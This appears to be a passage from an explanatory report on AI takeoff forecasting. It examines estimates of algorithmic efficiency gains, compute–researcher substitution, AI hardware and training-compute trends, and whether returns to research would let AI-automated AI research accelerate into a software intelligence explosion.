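Anson Ho considers a ninefold overestimate possible because of a comparison with controlled experiments. In the equation, the rate of progress is a fraction whose denominator measures how much extra text lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues estimated this denominator at about 0.04, but it was about 0.37 in the experiments. With the experimental figure, the compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

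Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. A ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons between old and new models, which gave halving times of 6 to 15 months without using the disputed number.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They attribute 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute, and find that better techniques matter more for smaller models. These results suggest that a company with fixed compute would hardly advance, though they would overstate the contribution of compute and understate that of algorithms if companies are more willing to pay for a huge training run when they trust their algorithms.

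### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Even an algorithm that works at every scale has to be discovered, and most discoveries require experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as chips, can replace another, such as researchers. Suppose chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by using about 20% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it hardly changes the ratio, the elasticity is close to zero.

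When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough additional researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and research eventually stalls without more chips, however many researchers there are. A standard formula for combining the two, with equal weights, is

research effort = (½ × chips^s + ½ × labor^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/elasticity

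If a company has 30 times as much labor but the same chips, its research effort rises 10.5-fold when the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips is 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, research effort rises only 1.9-fold, and no amount of labor could double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they compared the compute used per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

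As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. With an elasticity that high, AI researchers could in principle cause a software intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips, as long as new ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly.

But an experiment that was informative in 2016 might be too small to reveal anything about a model from 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity was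 −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The two versions therefore support opposite conclusions about a software intelligence explosion, and the data are too poor to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

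Even the 2024 ratio is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. The paper, whose coauthors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would mean that chips eventually limit research in this version as well.

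The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest training runs do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats this as an open question.

### How much compute did past inventions need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, took a more direct approach. He listed 36 inventions used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer experiments, for instance, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

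A quarter of the inventions needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a model. The compute used to develop the rest grew 2.53x a year. Barnett calculated that researchers could have made about half of the 36 inventions with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

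These figures leave out failed experiments, post-training, the unpublished inventions of closed companies such as OpenAI, and much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in large models. An idea whose published experiments used little computing power may have taken much more to find and confirm.

However, the growth in compute doesn't prove that new inventions need more of it. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more compute, so the trend may partly reflect how much hardware they had. He expects that if chips were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and work on questions that need less compute. In the polls behind the progress multiplier, researchers likewise expected that with a tenth of the compute, they would lose much less than nine-tenths of their speed.

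Smaller experiments help only if their results hold for large models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, researchers can already learn about large models from experiments a thousandth the size. This multiplies the number of useful experiments by 1,000 but doesn't change the elasticity, so additional researchers still run into a limit. To keep raising that limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will behave from small experiments.

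Such predictions are harder when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale. The transformer would have passed a small-scale test, because it beat the LSTM by a wide margin even in tiny models. The advice on balancing model size and training text did not hold up, partly because it was based on models that were too small. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale.

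### How long is the interval at fixed compute?

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough calculation for a company that already had the transformer in 2017 and kept its training compute fixed at the 2023 level throughout. By 2023, the later inventions in their table would have made its training at most 3.7 × 2.6 = 9.6 times as efficient, or about 1.5x a year. If the unexplained factor of 6.5 also belongs to those six years, the rate rises to about 2x a year. Patel and Han measured a rate between these two, 1.57x a year, at fixed compute.

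| Yearly gain at fixed compute | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.7 years |
| 2x | 3.3 years |
| 3x, for comparison | 2.1 years |

These rates leave out post-training, which has recently produced large gains, so a real company might do considerably better.

An average rate also poorly describes progress that comes mainly from rare inventions. If the same company had still been using LSTMs, discovering the transformer would have made it 352 times as efficient at once. A human-only interval could therefore be very short if researchers found something comparable early, or very long if they made only small improvements. This applies to Kokotajlo and Lifland's case in which a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) requires a scientific advance.

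Future algorithmic progress could still be fast even if it depends on scale. Forethought points out that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, and that a method with a large advantage is easier to notice. OpenBrain's compute would stop growing in 2027 after years of rapid expansion, so its researchers might have many ideas to try that had been useless at smaller scales. The past gives little indication of how many such ideas there would be.

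In the human-only counterfactual, staff and chips are both fixed, so each researcher can run as many experiments as before. A company that adds thousands of AI researchers without adding chips would face a much worse shortage of experiments. If chips and labor are complements, most of that new labor would be wasted.

Whitfill and Wu's two versions therefore have nearly opposite implications for the interval and the multiplier. If the elasticity is 2.58, growing compute steadily increased research effort in the past, and a company without that growth would progress more slowly than the historical rate. The version with an elasticity close to zero rests on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of large experiments stayed the same while algorithms improved. If that version is right, fixing the number of chips would hardly lengthen the interval, but AI labor would speed up research much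 less than in the first version. A forecaster who finds the second version more convincing should mainly lower the progress multiplier.

The growth that Barnett measured could still become a problem over longer intervals. He projects that by 2028 the median invention that requires training would use about 10^24 FLOP, 10 to 100 times less than it took to train a frontier model in 2025. Growing at 2.53x a year, the requirement would reach the amount used for those frontier models between about 2030 and 2033. OpenBrain would have enough chips for most of the four years from a superhuman coder (SC) to an SAR. But if the trend reflects what inventions need, its researchers would run short of chips long before the end of the 19 years from SAR to the next milestone.

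## How fast has AI hardware improved?

Outside the human-only counterfactual, engineers keep improving chips and companies keep buying more of them. Forecasters describe this growth with four quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip, 16-bit numbers | 1.36x | 2.3 years | 1.28x to 1.48x (90%, from a slightly earlier estimate) |
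| Performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 1.36x to 1.66x (90%) |
| Performance per watt | 1.40x | 2 years | Other estimates are 1.26x and 1.34x |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5x | 5.2 months | 4x to 6x (90%) |

The first three measure how good the chips are. Training compute grows much faster because companies also use more chips and train for longer.

### Per chip, per dollar and per watt

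A chip's performance is the number of operations it can do per second. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 AI chips, mostly with figures from manufacturers' datasheets, and finds that performance has risen 36% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers. The performance figures are theoretical peaks, and chips do fewer operations per second in real training runs.

A company with a fixed budget cares more about performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates this from purchases of 24 kinds of chip from 2023 through 2025. It divides the combined performance of the chips bought each quarter by their cost in constant 2025 dollars. The trend is an increase of 49% a year, but the data cover little more than one change of chip generation. Until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 line, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled as buyers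 moved to the newer Blackwell chips.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which first sold in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar grew 37-fold, or about 1.5x a year.

Prices also depend on profit margins. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google pays only its manufacturing partners for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. A company that switched to its own chips could therefore get a large one-time gain in performance per dollar without any improvement in the technology.

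Performance per watt, which matters when electricity is scarce, improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that it doubled every three years, or 26% a year.

### The one-off gain from shorter numbers

Chips also became faster because developers learned to train AI with less precise numbers. Storing each number in fewer bits means rounding it more coarsely, but lets the chip calculate faster. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers.

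Epoch AI found that chips are on average 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Part of this speedup comes from tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix multiplications that AI uses. Tensor cores and shorter number formats together account for about half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared.

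This gain is limited because developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, worth roughly a factor of 4. The gain also arrives slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* projects that 8-bit training could be standard by about 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following if developers can keep it stable. A doubling spread over four years adds about 19% a year for those four years only.

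Lower-precision numbers may speed up training by less than they raise a chip's peak speed. According to Nvidia, its Blackwell Ultra chip's peak speed is three times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but a benchmark training run with 4-bit numbers was only 1.9 times as fast as an earlier 8-bit entry.

The usual measures differ in whether they count the speed gained by using lower-precision numbers. Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves the figure unchanged. Training compute counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can report twice the training compute from the same chips.

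Operations per second also don't measure memory or communication between chips. In Epoch AI's older data, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, doubled only every four years. More recently, chips have improved faster at running AI agents than in raw speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. A takeoff model that estimates the number of AI researchers from operations per second would have missed much of that increase.

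### Better chips and more chips

Companies combine thousands of these chips in one place to train their largest models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected public data on about 500 such systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025.

The performance of these leading systems rose 2.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. More chips and better chips each contributed 1.6x a year. Performance per chip rose faster than the general trend because the leading systems tend to use the newest chips. Hardware cost rose 1.9x a year and power 2.0x, while performance per watt improved 1.34x.

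The growth rate depends on where the comparison starts. The fastest AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, at a US government laboratory. xAI's Colossus, the fastest in March 2025, was a little over 50 times as fast, which is growth of only about 1.9x a year. Summit was far ahead of most systems of its time, so the trend across the ten fastest systems is steeper than the growth from Summit to Colossus. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

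Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that performance per watt rose about 1.4x a year, close to the trend for individual chips, so most of the growth came from building bigger sites.

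The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the largest site's capacity will have doubled about every 11 months instead of every seven.

### What drives the growth in training compute

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, chips became 1.41x as fast, developers used 1.69x as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53x as long. These factors multiply to 3.65x a year, somewhat less than the measured 4.2x, mainly because developers don't disclose all three figures for every model.

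This split doesn't separate better value from bigger budgets. A rough calculation can do that for the 5x growth since 2020, for which Epoch AI gives an interval of 4x to 6x. Over the same period, the time spent on frontier training runs rose about 1.4x a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth in spending on chips has to supply whatever longer runs and better performance per dollar do not:

5x = 1.49x (performance per dollar) × 1.4x (longer runs) × 2.4x (more spending on chips)

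On a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar contributes 25% of the growth, longer runs 21% and spending 54%. The spending figure is calculated by dividing total growth by the other two factors, so it includes any errors in them. The resulting growth in spending is higher than the 1.9x growth in hardware cost that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading supercomputers.

A longer run is itself more expensive because it occupies the chips for more time. The 3.5x yearly growth in training costs therefore covers both of the last two factors, which multiply to about 3.4x. If companies stopped increasing what they spend on each run, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar:

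| What stops growing | Growth in training compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5x a year | 1.4 years |
| Length of training runs | 3.6x a year | 1.8 years |
| Spending on chips | 2.1x a year | 3.1 years |
| Both | 1.49x a year | 5.8 years |

Even the slowest rate of hardware improvement would shorten a human-only interval. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a company that could also replace its chips with better ones on the same budget would increase its effective compute tenfold in about 18 months, instead of 25 with better algorithms alone.

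The growth in run length is likely to end soon. A company that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and algorithms it has that day, and at some point it would do better to wait for improved ones. Suppose a company has chosen a release date and trains for the last T years before it. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, then

effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT), which is highest at T = 1/g

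With hardware improving 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, the combined growth rate g is ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, although the date could be from August 2025 to September 2029.

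Takeoff would make long training runs even less attractive. If a superhuman coder (SC) made algorithms improve five times as fast, the best run length would fall to about two months. Each run would then use only about a quarter as much compute unless the company gave it more chips.

The second row of the table may also be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power used for frontier training at only 2.4x a year, similar to the 2.3x growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Training runs can grow faster than that stock only by taking a larger share of it, which leaves a smaller share for experiments and customers.

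Spending faces limits too. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter (listed in its *AI data centers*). Further spending growth would increasingly depend on savings, lenders and outside investors.

### Why hardware responds slowly

Unlike a better algorithm, a better chip has to go through several slow stages before a company can use it.

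Designing a new generation of chips takes years. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200, its first Blackwell chip, in March 2024. A finished design then takes time to reach customers. In Epoch AI's sales data, Blackwell chips first made up more than half of spending in the second quarter of 2025, about 15 months after the B200's launch. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has recently begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

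Building a chip factory takes years. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Supplies of other components and processes can also run short. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which connects the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Converting factories from phone processors to AI processors would not have relieved either shortage.

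Supply can grow quickly once the factories exist. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

The chips also need data centers. Epoch AI estimates that companies take about 2.1 years to build one that uses a gigawatt of power. Its April 2026 review of OpenAI's Stargate project found 0.3 gigawatts in operation at the first site in Texas, while the whole project should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

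Forecasters disagree about whether electricity will be the tightest limit. Pilz and colleagues expected it to be, because on their trend the leading supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. In December 2025, several Epoch AI researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. The record for power at a single site has kept doubling every ten months, which so far supports their view. Companies could also spread a training run over several sites, although Epoch AI expects them to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

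### Hardware in takeoff models

These delays are a good reason to ignore AI-designed chips in a takeoff that lasts about a year. Suppose an SC tripled the pace of chip research as soon as it arrived. The performance per dollar of new designs would then grow 3.3x a year instead of 1.49x. But if those designs took 15 months to make up most purchases, the company would see almost none of this gain before takeoff ended.

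Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* holds hardware fixed altogether, but the same delays are a weaker reason to do that. Chips ordered two years earlier would keep arriving during takeoff. If the recent trend continued, the capacity of the largest site would more than triple in a year without any help from AI. Holding hardware fixed therefore makes takeoff look somewhat slower than it would be, and the error grows if takeoff lasts several years.

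Other models let AI speed up hardware progress as well, including full economic models in which chip research and investment are further inputs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | What the loop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and data | AI that can do AI research, and enough chips for its experiments |
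| Chip technology | The performance of each chip | AI that can do the research of chip designers and manufacturers, and factories that can make the new chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Robots or people to build and run chip factories, power plants and the industries that supply them |

The software loop alone could produce a software intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call an explosion driven by better software and better chips an AI-technological intelligence explosion, and one driven by all three loops a full-stack intelligence explosion. These last two would start more gradually, but they could happen even if software progress alone soon stalled. Davidson et al. estimate that the three loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

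The chip technology loop starts from a modest rate of improvement, and even that has required a growing research effort. AI could do much of the design work on a computer, but engineers would still have to test new manufacturing methods in factories. The chip production loop depends even more on physical work, so an AI that could only do research would have to direct human workers until it had capable robots.

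Long lead times delay these loops but don't necessarily keep them slow. A large data center takes about two years to build, yet the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, because companies start building long before they need the capacity. If companies expected AI to speed up chip production, they could likewise start expanding factories and power supplies before that AI existed.

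## How quickly do algorithmic improvements get harder to find?

Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. Later gains take more work, so a staff of constant size makes slower progress each year. How quickly the difficulty rises affects the length of the human-only intervals and determines whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down if AI did all the research.

### The law of motion for research

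Economists describe this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain the growing productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the output that researchers are trying to improve, such as the efficiency of an algorithm. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

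The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A grows. At β = 0.5, the same number of researchers improve A at half the original percentage rate once it has quadrupled.

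The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If the staff and the output both grow at steady rates, the extra researchers must exactly make up for the rising difficulty. This requires β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of I), and therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

A field that doubles its efficiency every year while doubling its staff every two years has an r of 2. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as the staff does, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative effort.

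### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose AI takes over all of the research at a company that buys no more chips. When its algorithms become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and the law becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each percentage gain in efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each gain takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

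*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of a company that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If every doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continued forever, the second series adds up to only eight months, so the model predicts infinite progress within that time, though in reality physical limits would stop it first.

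Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 3, that is 63% as long. An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be fast for a while. At r = 0.7, for example, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so if the first takes a month, five take about ten months and make the algorithms 32 times as efficient.

### What r does to human-only intervals

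In the human-only counterfactual, better algorithms add no researchers. If λ is 1, efficiency grows as cumulative effort to the power r, and

years for a tenfold gain = past effort × (10^(1/r) − 1)

Past effort is counted in years of work by the present staff. With 10 such years already done, the results are:

| r | Required growth in cumulative effort | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.8x | 58 |
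| 2.3 | 2.7x | 17 |
| 4 | 1.8x | 8 |

These figures are only illustrative, and 10 years of past effort is probably too much for a fast-growing company. At r = 1.2, efficiency would rise 12% in the first year, far less than the 2.83x a year that Ho and colleagues measured for language models.

A growing staff has done most of its work recently, so a staff that has always grown 50% a year has done only about 2.5 years' worth of work at its present size. For the total to be ten years' worth, growth would have to be about 10% a year. Tadepalli estimates, based largely on OpenAI's headcount, that staff at frontier laboratories has recently grown about 2.3x a year. At that rate, the total would be only 1.2 years' worth. This growth estimate leaves out academics and other companies, whose earlier discoveries the laboratories also use.

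The next table assumes that algorithms have improved 2.83x a year and that the staff has always grown at the rate in the first column. It then freezes the staff:

| Past staff growth per year | Implied r | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.7 | 2.7 years | 6.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.6 years | 12 years |
| 130% (2.3x a year) | 1.2 | 6.4 years | 47 years |
| If the historical rate simply continued | | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |

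The frozen staff initially makes progress at the historical rate, then slows down because improvements get harder to find and no new researchers join to compensate. Extending the historical rate therefore underestimates the human-only interval, and the error grows with the size of the gain. If the staff had been growing 130% a year, the estimate would be too short by a factor of about three for a tenfold gain and more than ten for a hundredfold gain.

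The error is smaller if researchers duplicate much of one another's work, because the extra researchers then contributed less to past progress and the company loses less by not hiring more of them. With staff growth of 50% a year, the tenfold gain takes 2.8 years if λ = 0.5, compared with 3.6 years if λ = 1.

### Chips and the wider economy

The best-known measurements of this kind come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). One of its cases is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper found that this doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

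Even with this 18-fold increase in research effort, r is about 5. The increase took roughly four decades, which is about 7% a year, while chip density doubled every two years, or grew 41% a year. Dividing the continuous growth rates gives r. Davidson's own estimates, which Eth and Davidson cite, are similar. Each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times historically, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, although these figures may be somewhat too high. "Ideas are getting harder to find" means only that β is above zero, not that r is below 1.

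The returns are much lower for the US economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues use data from Bloom and colleagues to calculate that research effort grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew 1.41% a year. The ratio of productivity growth to research effort growth is 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues report.

Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full law to the same data, allowing for random variation, and got 0.25. But they found little evidence in the data that research effort affects productivity at all. The two series rise together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent years would. They could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that additional researchers contribute nothing.

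Such estimates can still be useful, because there are good reasons to believe that researchers cause progress, but those reasons come from outside the data. An estimate of r also depends on whose work counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues note that critics of the Moore's law result argue that it changes under other reasonable measures of research input.

### Estimates for software

The longest detailed software record in the survey comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues tracked its efficiency from 2013 to 2024, converting each gain in playing strength into the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. Progress was mostly gradual, with a sudden jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. Such a jump would distort the estimates from a model that allows only small random variations, so the researchers built one that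 can include it.

Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson report its central values. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added estimates for language models. The table combines these with figures from Tadepalli, who mainly measures the cost of running AI instead of training it:

| Field | Measured output | r | Range |
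|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computing power for a given playing strength | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI systems in use | Mainly the cost of running AI at a given performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | Efficiency of the algorithms | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition, newer estimate | Efficiency of the algorithms | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Image recognition, older estimate | Training compute for a given performance | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
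| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of training data | 1.6 | |
| Language models | Efficiency of the algorithms | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Efficiency of the algorithms | 3.5 | |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges include 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to takeoff, and its range lies just above 1. However, Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of both research effort and progress are very imperfect.

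Research effort is especially hard to count in a young field. For chess, Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count the developers of leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group can grow much faster because it starts from a smaller base, which lowers r. Language models pose the same problem. With algorithms improving 2.83x a year, r is 1.2 if the relevant staff grows 2.3x a year and 2.6 if it grows 50% a year.

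Researchers can also leave out an input. If growth in experiment compute produced part of the progress, dividing all of the progress by staff growth overstates the staff's contribution. The resulting r is too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips.

There is also less evidence than the number of published estimates suggests. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weak evidence that those estimates are right.

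### From the data to a forecast

Eth and Davidson add a rough calculation for algorithms in general to the estimates from Epoch AI. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. The ratio of these two rates is 4, although Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution. They don't use the measured values directly.

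They then adjust r upward twice. Including advances other than better training algorithms, such as post-training and methods that let a model think faster, might double r. Including new abilities that efficiency measurements miss might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess for r is roughly 1 to 4.

Holding hardware fixed lowers the estimate again. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but Eth and Davidson doubt that this would fully compensate. Their final estimate is about 0.5 to 2. They expect the lower end if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if a company can make substantial progress with techniques that need less compute, such as better prompts or software that helps a model use tools.

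The data give values of r mostly between 0.8 and 1.6. Adjustments based on judgment then multiply these values by as much as four and roughly halve the resulting range. There is a sensible reason for each adjustment, but its size is a guess. Since any one of them could move r across the threshold, we can't tell from the final range whether AI research would accelerate by itself.

The value of r won't stay constant either, and must eventually fall to zero because fixed hardware can support only so much capability. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI that can do all of AI research. They argue that humans were the first species able to do science, but not necessarily the most capable one possible. Still, if r starts at 1.2, it can fall only a little before acceleration ends, far less than if it starts at 4.

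### The dispute over AI 2027's value

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that r is about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Ege Erdil, a coauthor of the survey, and Matthew Barnett argue that r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for the need for experiment compute and data. Even if r started above 1, Erdil and Barnett expect it to drop below 1 so soon that algorithmic efficiency would improve less than 10-fold.

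Kokotajlo and Lifland think the main disagreement is about new abilities. Most studies measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would rather measure how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new result, which could be enormous or even infinite if the old algorithm scales badly. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but they consider a factor of 2 too small.

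The argument is sound in principle, and Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with the older LSTM architecture gives one way to test how large the effect is. They estimate that, at the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, an LSTM would have needed 352 times as much compute to match a transformer, an upward gain of 8.5 doublings. Their exponents also imply that a transformer could have matched an LSTM of that scale with about 1/68 of the compute, a downward gain of 6.1 doublings. Measuring upward would therefore raise r by about 39%, which is less than Davidson's factor of 2.

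One invention isn't enough to answer the question, especially because this comparison measures only how well a model predicts text. An ability that appears only above some level of skill could be far more useful to researchers than the improvement in prediction suggests. But the evidence does not yet support an adjustment much larger than Davidson's.

### Different outputs, different values of r

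The disputed values also describe different things. Davidson's 1.2 is based on the efficiency of image recognition. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the progress multiplier as the output, so an r of 4 means that doubling cumulative effort makes AI research 16 times as fast, not algorithms 16 times as efficient.

The threshold of 1 applies when research input grows in proportion to the output being improved. Efficiency in running AI nearly meets this condition, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number that the same chips can run. (According to Tadepalli, acceleration also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.) Training efficiency affects research less directly. A company can use it to train a better model, but the resulting speedup in research depends on what that model can do. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the image-recognition estimate,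 which concerns training, cannot simply be treated as the condition for an explosion.

The progress multiplier feeds back most directly, but it has almost no history because it was always 1 until AI began to help with research. Researchers therefore can't compare its growth with the effort behind it, as they can with decades of improvements in chips or chess programs.

### Is an r of 4 evidence?

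Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated their r from their own forecast rather than estimating it from past progress. They used three inputs. The first is the 10-year stock of research. The second is the 5 human-only years from a median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a figure they based on their SC-to-SAR guess. The third is how much the progress multiplier would rise over those 5 years, which they put at about fivefold based on their survey of eight researchers.

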